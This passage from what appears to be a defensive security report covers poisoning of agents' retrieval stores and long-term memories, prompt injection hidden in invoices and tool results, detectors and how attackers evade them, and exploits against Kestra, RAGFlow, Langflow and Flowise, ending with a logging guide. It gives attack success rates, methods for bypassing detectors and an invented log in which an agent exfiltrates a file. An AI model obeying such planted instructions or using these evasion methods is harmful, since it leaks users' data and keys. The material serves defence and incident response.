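A false passage can do more damage if the system acts on what it reads. Chen, Xiang and colleagues studied this early on in *AgentPoison* (2024), using three agents: one planned a car's movements, one answered general-knowledge questions and one worked with health records. They planted examples of harmful actions, such as a sudden stop, among the past examples that the agents retrieve and imitate. The store was likely to return the planted examples only when the user's request contained a trigger phrase, so the agents otherwise behaved almost normally.

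The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80 per cent, but the results show that this figure measures retrieval. The attack caused the intended harm in 63 per cent of tests, and even that may overstate its effect. In one version of the health-records agent, the harmful outcome occurred in 65.6 per cent of tests, but the agent chose the attacker's action in only 21.5 per cent, so some of its ordinary mistakes probably counted as successes. The claim that the attack poisons less than 0.1 per cent of the store is also wrong for this agent, because two planted records among about 700 is nearly 0.3 per cent.

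AgentPoison requires the attacker to get text into the store and a trigger phrase into the victim's request. Agents with long-term memory can make both steps unnecessary, because their memory systems save facts, preferences or summaries to the store after each session. Suppose a supplier's invoice tells the purchasing agent that the company likes to send copies of all invoices to an outside address. An agent without memory might obey once, but one with memory could save the sentence as a preference and apply it to every later invoice.

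Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that assistants stored such false memories up to 99.8 per cent of the time with GPT-5.5 and up to 95 per cent with Kimi-K2.6. These rates cover only storage. The assistant still has to retrieve the memory later and act on it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed the whole process by giving agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and adding one malicious instruction to a single tool result. The table gives the percentage of later tasks in which an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna did what the attacker wanted.

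| Memory system | Simple instruction | Instruction tuned to the memory system | Mixed tasks after a long ordinary history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from a different mix of tasks, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. But adding a history of about 48 ordinary conversations reduced the attack's effect in every system, because there were then many other memories to retrieve besides the planted one. New agents with nearly empty memories may be at the greatest risk. A low rate per task can still add up over time. With Memora, the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once in 45 per cent of the sequences that followed a long history.

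Agents can also copy a planted instruction into new memories when they record what they have done. With the tuned instruction in A-MEM, about 13 per cent of the poisoned retrievals returned only later copies, which deleting the original entry would not have removed.

Dash, Ge and colleagues found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) that agents are easier to exploit when they write and retrieve memories more aggressively, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. Saving less is only a partial defence, because *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive memory systems that save selectively. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports that defences specific to memory are still scarce.

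All these success rates come from experiments, and it isn't known how often attackers have poisoned a real company's store. Memory poisoning, though, seems to have moved beyond the laboratory. Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's security researchers on "AI Recommendation Poisoning", the manipulation of AI memory for profit. A shortage of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a poisoned answer looks like an ordinary mistake and few companies would investigate it as an attack.

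### Detectors and attackers who adapt

Many detectors look for unusual wording. A common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of *T* tokens it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Zou and colleagues found that any threshold strict enough to catch most planted texts also flagged a large share of legitimate ones, because the planted texts were mostly fluent prose. Their method is hard to reproduce, since the "model" they name is a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities. But Chen and colleagues got a similar result. With a perplexity filter in place, their attack still succeeded in 47 per cent of tests on the driving agent and 61 per cent on the question-answering agent.

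Other detectors look for text that reads like an instruction to the model. Jin and colleagues tested two of these, PromptGuard and DataSentinel, alongside their own detector, CleanBase, which looks for clusters of similar documents. CleanBase links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It then flags every group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

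| Detector | Harmless items flagged | Caught at first | Caught when the attack changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | Nearly all texts with open instructions | 64% of PoisonedRAG texts |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 30–81% of texts with open instructions | 2% of PoisonedRAG texts |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 94% of PoisonedRAG texts | 80% after rewording |
| CleanBase, if the attacker knows the embedding models | 1.9% | 66% of PoisonedRAG texts | 4% after optimisation |
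| Gap between similarity scores (HotpotQA) | 1% of clean searches | 59 of 60 bad answers, one planted text per question | 0 of 96 bad answers, five planted texts per question |

PromptGuard and DataSentinel do worse on PoisonedRAG because its texts state false facts rather than give the model instructions. CleanBase does better, but it can't detect fewer than three planted texts per question. An attacker can evade it by planting only two, but the attack then succeeds less often. On a store of financial questions with no defence, reducing the number of planted texts from five to two lowered the success rate from 42 to 29 per cent.

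CleanBase's low false-positive rate still means that it flags about 48,000 harmless passages in the NQ store, far too many to check by hand. Jin and colleagues found that deleting them hardly affected answer quality, because the test stores contain many overlapping documents. But a company may have only one document stating its refund period. It may also have dozens of near-identical contracts, which CleanBase could mistake for an attack. Removing only exact copies would avoid this mistake, but it had no effect on PoisonedRAG, whose texts all differ slightly.

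The last row of the table comes from Dahal and Xiong, who looked for a retrieved passage that scored far above the others. This works when one planted text stands out among genuine ones. With five planted texts, all the retrieved passages probably scored about the same, leaving no gap to detect. An attacker could defeat this detector by planting more texts, without knowing it was there. CleanBase misses small groups of planted texts and the score gap disappears with large ones, so a company might benefit from using both detectors, although neither paper tests the combination.

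*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports better figures for its detector, RAGDefender, which caught 97 per cent of planted passages with no false alarms. It attributes the misses to planted passages that closely resembled legitimate ones. Attackers are likely to write more passages like these, so the detection rate may fall.

Disagreement between documents is another possible sign. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage, or from small groups of passages, and combines them. TrustRAG removes suspicious passages and then compares the rest with what the model already knows. Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of both and measured how many answers endorsed the false claim. With one planted text per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG reduced the number from 35 to 11 per 100. The RobustRAG version made little difference there, but on NQ it reduced the number from 42 to 20. Instructing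 the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number on HotpotQA from 35 to 61.

Comparing passages can't help if the attacker planted every retrieved passage, because there is no genuine passage to compare them with. TrustRAG still blocked many false answers then, probably because it also uses the model's own knowledge, which would be of little use for private company facts. TrustRAG also discards good evidence. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of questions for which the system retrieved a correct document from 66 to 55 per cent and increased the time per question from 8.4 to 19.9 seconds.

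*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) filters passages using the model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of its input. Attacks designed to evade this filter succeeded up to 35 per cent of the time. The attacker had to optimise every planted text separately, which took much longer, so the filter would at least slow down a large campaign.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If prevention fails, a company needs to find the text behind a bad answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, a system that traces a wrong answer back to the stored texts that caused it. The paper compares RAGOrigin with several other methods, including RAGForensics, which retrieves one group of texts after another and asks a language model to identify the poisoned ones.

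A simpler approach is to ask the question again with different passages. Dahal and Xiong did this with five planted texts per NQ question. Of 90 false answers that appeared only after the planting, 87 disappeared when they removed all the planted texts. But an investigator doesn't know in advance which texts to remove, and removing one at a time may change nothing if the other four support the same claim. Giving the model each passage alone works better. In 91 of 92 cases, at least one planted text produced the false answer by itself.

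An attacker could try to defeat this test with a text that misleads the model only when combined with an honest passage. Dahal and Xiong tried 311 such combinations. Only seven worked as intended on the smaller Llama model, and none did on the larger one, so this kind of evasion seems difficult for now.

To find out who added the passage, the company needs a provenance record, a record of where each stored text came from. A useful record would include the original file or web address, the account or job that loaded the text, the time, any approval, and a hash of the text. After tracing a bad answer to one passage, an investigator can then look up everything else the same account loaded, which may include texts planted for questions nobody has asked yet.

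Provenance can also prevent some attacks. An agent that approves payments could retrieve only from documents that the finance department has approved, however well another passage matches the question. This rule depends on a document's approval rather than its wording, so rewording a planted text won't get around it. An attacker would have to take over an approved account or change a document before its approval. An intruder with write access to the store could also forge provenance records kept beside the passages, so the company needs a separate copy of those records that the store's credentials can't change.

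Agent memories need the same records, including the session and tool result each one came from. When an agent writes a new memory based on an old one, the new entry has to record the original source. Otherwise, an instruction copied from a supplier's invoice will look like the agent's own note.

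## Code execution through workflow platforms: Kestra, RAGFlow and agent frameworks

An attacker who gets into the orchestration layer can use an agent's tools directly, without planting a passage and waiting for the agent to retrieve it and misuse them. Orchestration software is hard to secure because its purpose is to run tasks. An attacker needs a flaw to run code on most servers, but anyone allowed to create a workflow on a workflow platform can usually add a step that runs a script, so the login is the main barrier to remote code execution.

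Running each step's script in its own container gives only partial protection, because a step that updates the accounting system still needs a connection to that system and a password for it. Patching also has limits, because an attacker with a workflow author's password can run scripts on a fully updated server.

### Kestra: from a login bypass to other containers' secrets

Kestra is an open-source platform that runs workflows in response to events. It leaves one settings address, ending in "/configs", open to callers who haven't logged in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49869 Detail* (2026), the login check recognised this address only by its ending. Many of Kestra's other addresses end in a name that the caller chooses, so an attacker could choose "configs" and skip the login. The attacker could then run code without a second flaw, because Kestra's shell and Python script steps are on by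 default and run with administrator rights inside the container.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026), published on 26 June, gives the flaw the maximum score of 10. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix it. CISA noted on 29 June that exploit code existed, but did not add the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities until 2 September, 68 days after the record was published. A second record, CVE-2026-53576, appeared four minutes before CVE-2026-49869 and seems to describe the same flaw, so scanners may report it under different numbers.

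Microsoft investigated an intrusion into a Kestra server and has high confidence that the attacker probably got in through CVE-2026-49869, but a summary table in the same post lists the flaw only as relevant context. The process records show Kestra's worker, the part that runs tasks, starting command shells. A workflow created with a stolen password would leave the same records, and Microsoft doesn't publish the web request that would show whether the attacker used the flaw.

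The malicious workflow opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. Microsoft recorded two shell sessions close together, and the intruder did little until the second.

The intruder began with Docker, the software that runs containers on the machine. Programs control Docker through a local connection called the Docker socket. OSV's *CVE-2026-53576* (2026) notes that Kestra's official setup file makes this socket available inside Kestra's container. This lets a workflow start containers for its own steps, but a malicious workflow can also use it to inspect other containers on the machine. The intruder listed the running containers and read the secrets in their environment variables.

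The attack exposed the other containers' secrets whether or not those containers had flaws of their own, so a company in this position has to replace the secrets of every container on the machine, including those unrelated to Kestra. Access to the socket usually also lets an intruder take over the whole machine by starting a new container with administrator rights, although Microsoft doesn't report that this happened. Removing the socket from Kestra's container would have blocked this part of the attack, but it would also have broken any workflow that starts containers.

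The intruder then downloaded the XMRig miner from a public source, renamed it and left it running in the background. In a later workflow run, a script collected more data, encoded it and saved it in Kestra's key-value store, where workflows normally keep small pieces of information. Microsoft doesn't say how the intruder retrieved the data. If the login bypass still worked, the intruder could probably have read it through Kestra, without an outgoing connection that a firewall could block.

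FireCompass (2026), which sells attack testing, also reports that attackers used the Kestra flaw for reverse shells and cryptocurrency miners. The description matches Microsoft's case so closely that it may not be independent evidence.

### RAGFlow: keys captured as users entered them

RAGFlow is a document-retrieval system whose users enter a provider key when they connect it to a model. In Microsoft's RAGFlow case, the attacker wanted these keys and did not install a miner.

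The first sign was an out-of-band callback from RAGFlow's server process to Burp Collaborator, a callback service for security testers. An outsider had supplied the web address, so this looks like server-side request forgery, in which an outsider makes a server send requests for them. RAGFlow used its own web client and started no other program, so the request did not appear in the process ancestry.

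Code execution followed several days later. Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker probably entered through the exposed RAGFlow application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the code run. The candidates it lists include two flaws involving code hidden in a text template, one that lets an attacker overwrite files through a document parser, and one that gets around the restrictions on code steps. Microsoft couldn't distinguish between them from its records because the relevant code all runs inside the same server process.

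The callback and the later theft used different outside servers, so different attackers may have been responsible. The callback was still a useful warning because it came days before anyone took a key and showed that strangers could make the server contact addresses of their choice.

The attacker then ran a series of Python scripts without opening an interactive shell. The first found RAGFlow's installation folder and created a hidden file there. The next changed RAGFlow's startup code to load that file at every start. The hidden code wrapped the function that saves model settings. When a user entered a provider key, the code sent the key, the model's name and the endpoint address to the attacker. RAGFlow then saved the settings as usual. The code suppressed any transfer errors so the user wouldn't notice.

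If the company replaces its stolen keys before removing the hidden code, the attacker gets the new ones too. The company should cancel the old keys at once, but enter replacements only after rebuilding the service from a clean image. Restarting RAGFlow isn't enough, because the altered startup code loads the hidden file again. The hidden code captured only keys that users entered after it was installed, but an attacker who can run code inside RAGFlow may also be able to read the keys already stored there.

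### Instructions sent blindly to agents

Wiz reports that attackers also tried to run commands by asking agents to run them. They targeted honeypots running LangChain, a library for building agents; Flowise, a visual tool for building them; OpenWebUI, a chat interface for language models; and Node-RED, a visual tool for connecting devices and online services.

Wiz calls the method blind prompt injection because the attacker can't see the command's output. The attacker sends the agent an instruction to look up an internet address that the attacker controls. If the agent has a command-line tool and follows the instruction, the lookup reaches the attacker's server as an out-of-band callback. Each lookup contains a different identifier, so an attacker who sends the instruction to thousands of servers can tell which ones performed the lookup.

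Wiz recorded the programs that the servers started and the lookups that followed, but it did not capture any of these prompts. The prompt it prints is a reconstruction based on those records and on public guides to prompt injection. The commands are well documented, but the evidence that a model issued them is indirect. Node-RED, for example, has a built-in step for running system commands, so a stranger who can edit workflows on an open Node-RED server can run commands without using a model. Wiz doesn't explain how it ruled out this possibility.

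After a successful callback, the server fetched further commands from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. The harmful commands were therefore missing from the application's logs, and the attacker could change them at any time. Successful sessions ended with XMRig running from Node-RED's program folder.

On a Langflow honeypot, an attacker renamed a miner "unicorn" and hid it in a folder named ".claude", the name that the coding agent Claude Code uses for its settings folder. An administrator who expects AI tools on the machine could easily ignore it. But there is little reason to have Claude Code on a production Langflow server, and a settings folder shouldn't contain a program that constantly uses the processor. A SOC that knows which AI tools belong on each server can flag a ".claude" folder where Claude Code isn't expected.

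### Exploited flaws in Langflow and Flowise

Langflow is a visual tool for building agents. Its users can make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without an account. In CVE-2026-33017, visitors could also submit a new workflow definition containing Python code, which the server ran without restrictions.

GitHub published the advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Sysdig's honeypots recorded the first attack 20 hours later, at 16:04 the next day. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concludes that attackers worked from the advisory, which described the vulnerable function. Attackers may have needed less time than this, because Sysdig set up these honeypots only after the advisory appeared and could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere. All the report's evidence comes from honeypots, although its title refers to compromised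 Langflow pipelines.

Attacks came from six addresses over 48 hours. Four of them sent the same harmless test command, with a callback to report the result, and Sysdig thinks one operator was probably behind all four. The other two addresses sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two attackers. At 20:55, nearly five hours after the first test, one of them began copying environment variables and later read files containing application secrets.

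Exploitation of CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in Flowise, took much longer to become known. Users enter the settings for connecting Flowise to an MCP tool server as text. Flowise only needed to read values from this text, but it executed the text as JavaScript with the Flowise server's full rights. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* reports that VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, saw the first attempts to exploit the flaw more than six months after it became public. VulnCheck also counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the internet, but it is unclear how many run a vulnerable version.

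| Flaw | Public disclosure | First public evidence of exploitation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | 22 September 2025 | VulnCheck's report, by 10 April 2026 | More than six months |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March 2026 | Sysdig's honeypots, 18 March 2026 | 20 hours |
| Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | 26 June 2026 | Microsoft's post, 26 August 2026 | Two months at most |

The Flowise dates come from GCVE, a vulnerability database that updated the flaw's status as a known exploited vulnerability on 10 April. Attackers needed an API token for Flowise but no credentials for Langflow, which probably explains part of the difference between the intervals. The intervals also depend on when someone was looking for attacks. Sysdig built honeypots specifically for the Langflow flaw, while attacks on Flowise could have gone unseen for months.

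Attackers have exploited several other Langflow flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768 on 1 September. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a stranger read files on the server, including the secret key that signs Langflow's login tokens. CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its users, saw attempts to exploit it from 275 IP addresses between 19 and 31 August. Owners have to replace the signing key as well as update Langflow, because anyone who copied the old key could otherwise keep forging logins.

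### Tool servers open to strangers

Langflow can also act as a tool server and offer its workflows to other agents through MCP. On 28 October, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed two flaws that attackers could exploit without an account. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM as saying that an attacker could run code through "model context protocol tool enumeration", which means asking a server what tools it has. Every agent does this when it connects, so the request alone wouldn't look unusual.

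The other flaw involves automatic login, a developer convenience that Langflow turned on by default. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that the server gave full administrator access to anyone who requested an automatic login. Earlier fixes had shortened how long the access lasted, but strangers could still get it. Langflow 1.13.0 fixes both flaws and turns automatic login off by default. By 30 October, CISA had not listed either flaw as exploited.

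A tool server that requires no login can be dangerous even without a flaw in its code, because a stranger can call its tools directly. A tool that queries a customer database will return the same records to a stranger as to the company's agent.

The number of exposed tool servers is uncertain. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 on 28 April and more than 21,000 on 6 May. Censys had started looking for them only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably comes from its scanners finding servers that were already online. Some servers also look like tool servers but aren't, so *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) sends MCP's opening message to each candidate and keeps only those that give a valid reply.

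*Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed only 640 production servers in July and tested 414 of them. About 380 of those tested (91.8 per cent) didn't use OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. Some of these may have used another kind of login or offered only public information, so they weren't necessarily all open. More worryingly, the confirmed servers had 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. About 42 per cent of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, so a company that checks for exposed tool servers once a month could miss many of its own.

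An earlier survey by the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the company checked 119 by hand and that all of them listed their tools without a login. Such a server may still block strangers from running the tools, but the list helps an attacker choose a target.

Automated ratings don't reliably show which tool servers are dangerous. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a July study in which existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, but the study found these ratings unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63 per cent in its lowest risk band. A SOC can use a poor score to decide what to inspect first, but still has to check who can reach the server and what its tools can do.

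### Telling an attack from ordinary work

Unlike a model gateway, Kestra may start a shell hundreds of times a day, so an alert on every shell would be useless. The SOC has to look at who created the workflow, what its programs read and where they connect.

| Activity | Ordinary workflow | Malicious workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Known employee or deployment job; matches a reviewed change | No logged-in user, or an unfamiliar address; no matching change |
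| Shell | Runs the scripted commands and ends with the task | Takes commands from outside; leaves programs running after the task |
| Docker socket | Starts and removes containers for its own steps | Lists other containers and reads their settings |
| Network | Contacts the systems named in the workflow | Contacts a callback service, mining pool or bare IP address |
| Key-value store | Holds small values that a workflow later uses | Holds large encoded blocks that no workflow uses |
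| Application files | Change during an update | Change between updates, especially startup files |

CyberExperts recommends looking for Kestra workflow runs that have no matching logged-in user. This check doesn't depend on what the attacker did after bypassing the login, but it would miss an attacker who logged in with a stolen password. CyberExperts also suggests searching for workflows named "configs". That search should include namespaces, which Kestra uses to group workflows, because OSV's description shows that an attacker could put the word there too.

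Comparing the workflows on the server with approved copies in a code repository would catch a malicious workflow however the attacker logged in. This works well if developers make all their changes through the repository, but it will produce many false alarms if they also edit workflows directly in Kestra. An attacker can also delete a workflow after running it, so the SOC needs a record of each creation and deletion as well as a list of current workflows.

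| Case | Signal before the damage | Damage | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestra | New workflow; worker opens a connection for outside commands | Secrets read from other containers; mining | Not published |
| RAGFlow | Server fetches an address supplied by an outsider | Capture of new provider keys | Several days |
| Langflow honeypots | Test command and callback | Copying of environment variables | Nearly five hours |
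| Agent honeypots | Lookup of a callback address | Mining | Not published |

Callbacks gave the earliest published warning in three of the four cases. A SOC can detect them in DNS logs, which also cover requests like RAGFlow's that start no new program. Attackers can avoid well-known callback services by using their own domains. A list of approved destinations would still catch these callbacks, but it is harder to maintain for a workflow platform than for a gateway because each new workflow may need to contact another system.

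Defenders may also have less time than the five hours seen on Langflow. The first tests and the data theft came from different addresses, and one attacker went from looking around to trying to install more software in a single session. Many scanners send callback tests and never return, so a SOC can't treat every attempt as a break-in. A callback that leaves the company's server is much more serious than an incoming request that tries to trigger one.

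Sysdig says its monitoring software's existing rules cover each stage of the Langflow attacks, including reading sensitive files and looking up callback domains. These rules don't require knowledge of the particular flaw. They can still produce false alarms on a platform where workflows legitimately read passwords and contact outside systems, so Microsoft recommends combining signals. A Kestra task that reads other containers' settings and then contacts an unfamiliar server deserves an urgent response, even if each action has an innocent explanation.

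Microsoft also publishes a search for suspicious programs started by LiteLLM, RAGFlow or Kestra. Most of its terms, such as names of database software, come from the LiteLLM intrusion, and none refers to the Docker socket. A SOC running Kestra would need to add a term for the socket, or the search could miss the intruder reading the other containers' secrets.

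## The records a security team needs from each layer

Searches like Microsoft's only work on records a company has already collected, and logging for many of the most useful records is off by default. Mooney observes in *Abusing AI infrastructure* that AI services often launch without adequate logging. A SOC can't collect logs from a service it doesn't know about, so it has to start with an inventory.

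### Listing AI services and finding the missing ones

An inventory entry needs the service's owner, its software version, the networks that can reach it, the keys it holds and the place its logs go. It should also give the versions of the main libraries, such as LiteLLM's copy of Starlette. It should identify each key by a hash or a few characters, so that a thief who copies the inventory doesn't get the keys. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, by Hawkins and Thompson, relays advice to also list models, workspaces, pipelines, datasets and any outside software they depend on.

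Teams often set up AI services without telling anyone, and no single search will find them all.

| Where to look | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and expense claims | Paid accounts with model providers | Free and self-hosted models |
| Lists of resources in cloud accounts | Model endpoints, keys and databases | Personal accounts; office machines |
| Name-lookup and firewall records | Machines that contact model providers or Hugging Face | Models that run entirely on one machine |
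| Scan of the internal network | Usual ports, such as 11434 for Ollama, 4000 for LiteLLM and 6333 for Qdrant | Changed ports; services open only to their own machine |
| Software and process lists | Installed packages, inference servers and tool servers | Machines without monitoring software |
| Shodan or Censys | Services that strangers can reach | Everything on private networks |

Continuously collected records, such as name lookups, help catch short-lived tool servers. Red Canary's *Threats to AI infrastructure* recommends routing all teams' model access through a central gateway such as LiteLLM. Once they use it, a direct connection from any other machine to a model provider is a good indication of an unregistered service. However, this makes the gateway an even more valuable target.

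### What each record should contain

| Layer | Fields to keep | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint and gateway | Caller, key identifier, model, token counts, source address, error | Who used which key, and how much |
| Vector store | Caller, collection, operation, number of results, changes | Whether someone copied or altered documents |
| Orchestration layer and tool servers | Workflow edits and their authors, tool calls, process starts | What an agent did and who changed its instructions |
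| Cloud account | Calls to AI services, new permissions, changes to logging | Whether an intruder tested access or hid activity |
| Identity system | Logins, new keys, changes to roles | Whose account the intruder used |
| Network | Source, destination, time, amount of data | Where stolen data may have gone |
| Name lookups | Requesting machine, domain name, time | Callbacks and unfamiliar services |

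The gateway should record the model the caller requested and the one that processed the request, because a difference could mean someone has diverted the request. It should record the same fields for failed requests as for successful ones, since a thief testing a key often causes several failures first.

For tool servers, Red Canary advises checking that the logs contain enough detail to reconstruct what the agent tried to do. An ordinary web log may show only that someone contacted the server, not which tool they called.

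### What the software records by default

| Software | On by default | Has to be switched on | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Caller, address and type of request, in the account's general log | Prompts, answers and token counts; use of Bedrock's agents and document stores | July and September 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Totals for usage and performance | Log of individual requests; prompts and answers, through a separate gateway | 2025 to July 2026 |
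| LiteLLM | Key, team, model, tokens, cost and errors | Prompts and answers | November 2026 |
| Qdrant, self-hosted | No audit log | Log of API operations | December 2026 |
| Qdrant Cloud | Log of API operations | Nothing further | December 2026 |
| Ollama | Path, status and client address of each request | Debug mode, which can add prompts | 2025 releases |
| vLLM | Path, status and client address of each request | Details of each model request | 2025 releases |
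| Chroma | General server messages | Request traces | 2025 releases |
| Milvus | General server messages | Access log with user, address, operation and collection | 2025 releases |

Defaults change between versions, so an operator should send a test request to each installed service and check what reaches the SOC. The test matters most for the last four rows, which describe older releases. Google Cloud's data-access audit logs, which cover requests to models, are also off by default.

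Bedrock's prompt log can miss requests even when an operator has turned it on. The setting applies to one region at a time, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, but attackers often try a stolen key in several. The log also leaves out requests through a newer endpoint called bedrock-mantle. It records the account or role behind each request but not the source IP address, which an investigator has to find in CloudTrail, AWS's general account log. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that CloudTrail records the use of Bedrock's agents and document stores only if operators turn on extra "data events".

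Bedrock puts up to 100 KB of text directly in a log entry and sends anything longer to a storage bucket, if the operator has set one up. A 50,000-token prompt is about 200 KB of English text, so a company that logs only to CloudWatch, AWS's log service, could lose the text of its agents' longest requests, which may include the retrieved passage that misled the model.

Azure generates logs of individual requests but doesn't keep them until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting", according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. Trend Micro reported the same default in July 2026. These logs omit prompts and answers, and Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* says that recording them requires Azure's separate API Management gateway. In a sample event in Elastic's *Azure OpenAI*, the log hides the last part of the caller's IP address, leaving 256 possible addresses. An investigator could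 recognise an unfamiliar network from this but couldn't be sure which machine made the request.

LiteLLM's defaults are better suited to investigating stolen keys. LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs* shows that the gateway records successful and failed requests without storing their text. Operators can leave out some fields to save space, but if they drop the team and user fields, the SOC can't use old records to find out who owned a deleted key. Another setting protects employees' privacy by removing key, user and team details from records sent to outside monitoring systems, but those are the details an investigator needs most.

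LiteLLM has a separate log of changes to keys, teams, users and models, which requires a paid licence. Before version 1.84.0, according to LiteLLM's *Audit Logs*, any caller could choose the name recorded as the author of a change, so the key identifier is more reliable than the name in older entries. The listed changes also don't include general settings. According to LiteLLM's *UI Spend Log Settings*, an administrator can turn on prompt storage without a restart, so an intruder with the master key might be able to do the same and collect everyone's prompts without leaving an entry in the change log.

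The gateway stores the request records in its own database, where an intruder could delete them. Elastic's *LiteLLM Integration* describes two ways to copy records to a security team's system. The collector can fetch them with a gateway key, or LiteLLM can write them to a storage bucket. The bucket is safer in one respect, because the collector doesn't need a gateway key that someone could steal.

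Qdrant's audit log records the time, operation, collection, client address and whether the server allowed the request, but not how many results a search returned. According to Qdrant's *Security & Access Control*, the log names a user only if the request carries a token with a name in it, so applications using ordinary keys on a self-hosted server may look alike. The server keeps seven daily files by default. When Qdrant noticed its own breach on 3 December, a log with this default would have gone back only to 27 November, possibly too late to cover the first access.

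Searching the Qdrant log can also give a false sense of safety. If an analyst misspells a field name or gets its capitalisation wrong, the search returns no matches and no error. A search without a limit returns only the 100 newest entries. Analysts should first search for an event they know took place.

### Following one action through several services

A single answer from an agent can leave records in five or six systems. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for producing telemetry, represents the whole process as a trace and each timed step, such as a search or a model request, as a span. Applications that follow its conventions for generative AI use the same field names, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the requested model, so a SOC can search many applications with one query. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for telemetry, shows that a Python program using OpenAI's library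 needs only one extra instruction to start producing these records.

The conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June and had no official release there by 21 August. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, existing software should keep its older field names unless the operator chooses the new ones. Two applications in the same company may therefore use different field names for the same data, and the SOC has to translate between them.

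The standard fields for a model request don't include the API key or the caller's network address, which limits their use in security work. The application making the request also produces the record. A thief who uses a stolen key on another computer therefore leaves no such record, and the company still needs logs from the gateway or provider.

Services join their records with a shared request identifier. It is usually sent in a web header called `traceparent`, which contains one identifier for the whole action and another for the current step. Each service copies the first identifier and replaces the second. Since tool calls don't always travel over the web, Model Context Protocol specifies where to put the `traceparent` value inside an MCP message.

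The MCP version of 28 July 2026 removed the session number that used to link a client's calls, which made this identifier more important (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also requires web requests to name the tool in a header, so a proxy can log the tool without reading or storing the data sent to it. Servers reject a request if the header and the message don't match, so an attacker can't call one tool under another's name.

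In this invented example, the purchasing agent follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's document. The identifier would normally have 32 characters.

```
09:14:02 agent       trace=7f3a user=clerk-17 workflow=invoice-status
09:14:02 retrieval   trace=7f3a collection=suppliers documents=d81,d204 results=2
09:14:03 gateway     trace=7f3a key=purchasing model=model-a tokens=3120/46 source=10.0.4.12
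09:14:04 tool-server trace=7f3a tool=send_file result=ok
09:14:05 firewall    source=10.0.4.20 destination=203.0.113.50 bytes=48200
```

The clerk asked only for the status of an invoice, yet two seconds later the agent sent a file. The retrieval line comes from the agent's telemetry, because Qdrant's audit log doesn't list the documents returned. With the document numbers, an analyst can read both passages in the store and look up who loaded them. The firewall line has no trace identifier, so the analyst has to match it by machine and time, and on a busy tool server it might match several calls.

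If a thief had used the purchasing key directly, the gateway line would appear without the agent and retrieval lines. The missing lines would be useful evidence only if legitimate applications reliably send identifiers. An attacker can also invent an identifier or copy a real one, so a matching identifier doesn't prove a request was legitimate.

Older or incompletely configured software can break the link between records. According to Strands Agents, a library for building agents, version 2 of MCP's Python package passes the identifier on automatically, but version 1 needs modification. MCP's Ruby package preserves the identifier, but the operator has to connect it to the tracing system, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. Qdrant records only the first identifier it finds among three possible headers, and it checks `x-request-id` before `traceparent`. If an application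 sends different values in those two headers, the database's log line won't match the others.

### Whether to store prompts and answers

The five lines show what the agent did but don't contain the text that led it to act. Red Canary, which sells threat detection, recommends sending all model requests through a proxy that logs and inspects them, so that analysts can look for prompt injection. OpenTelemetry advises against recording prompts and answers by default, citing their sensitivity, storage cost and legal restrictions.

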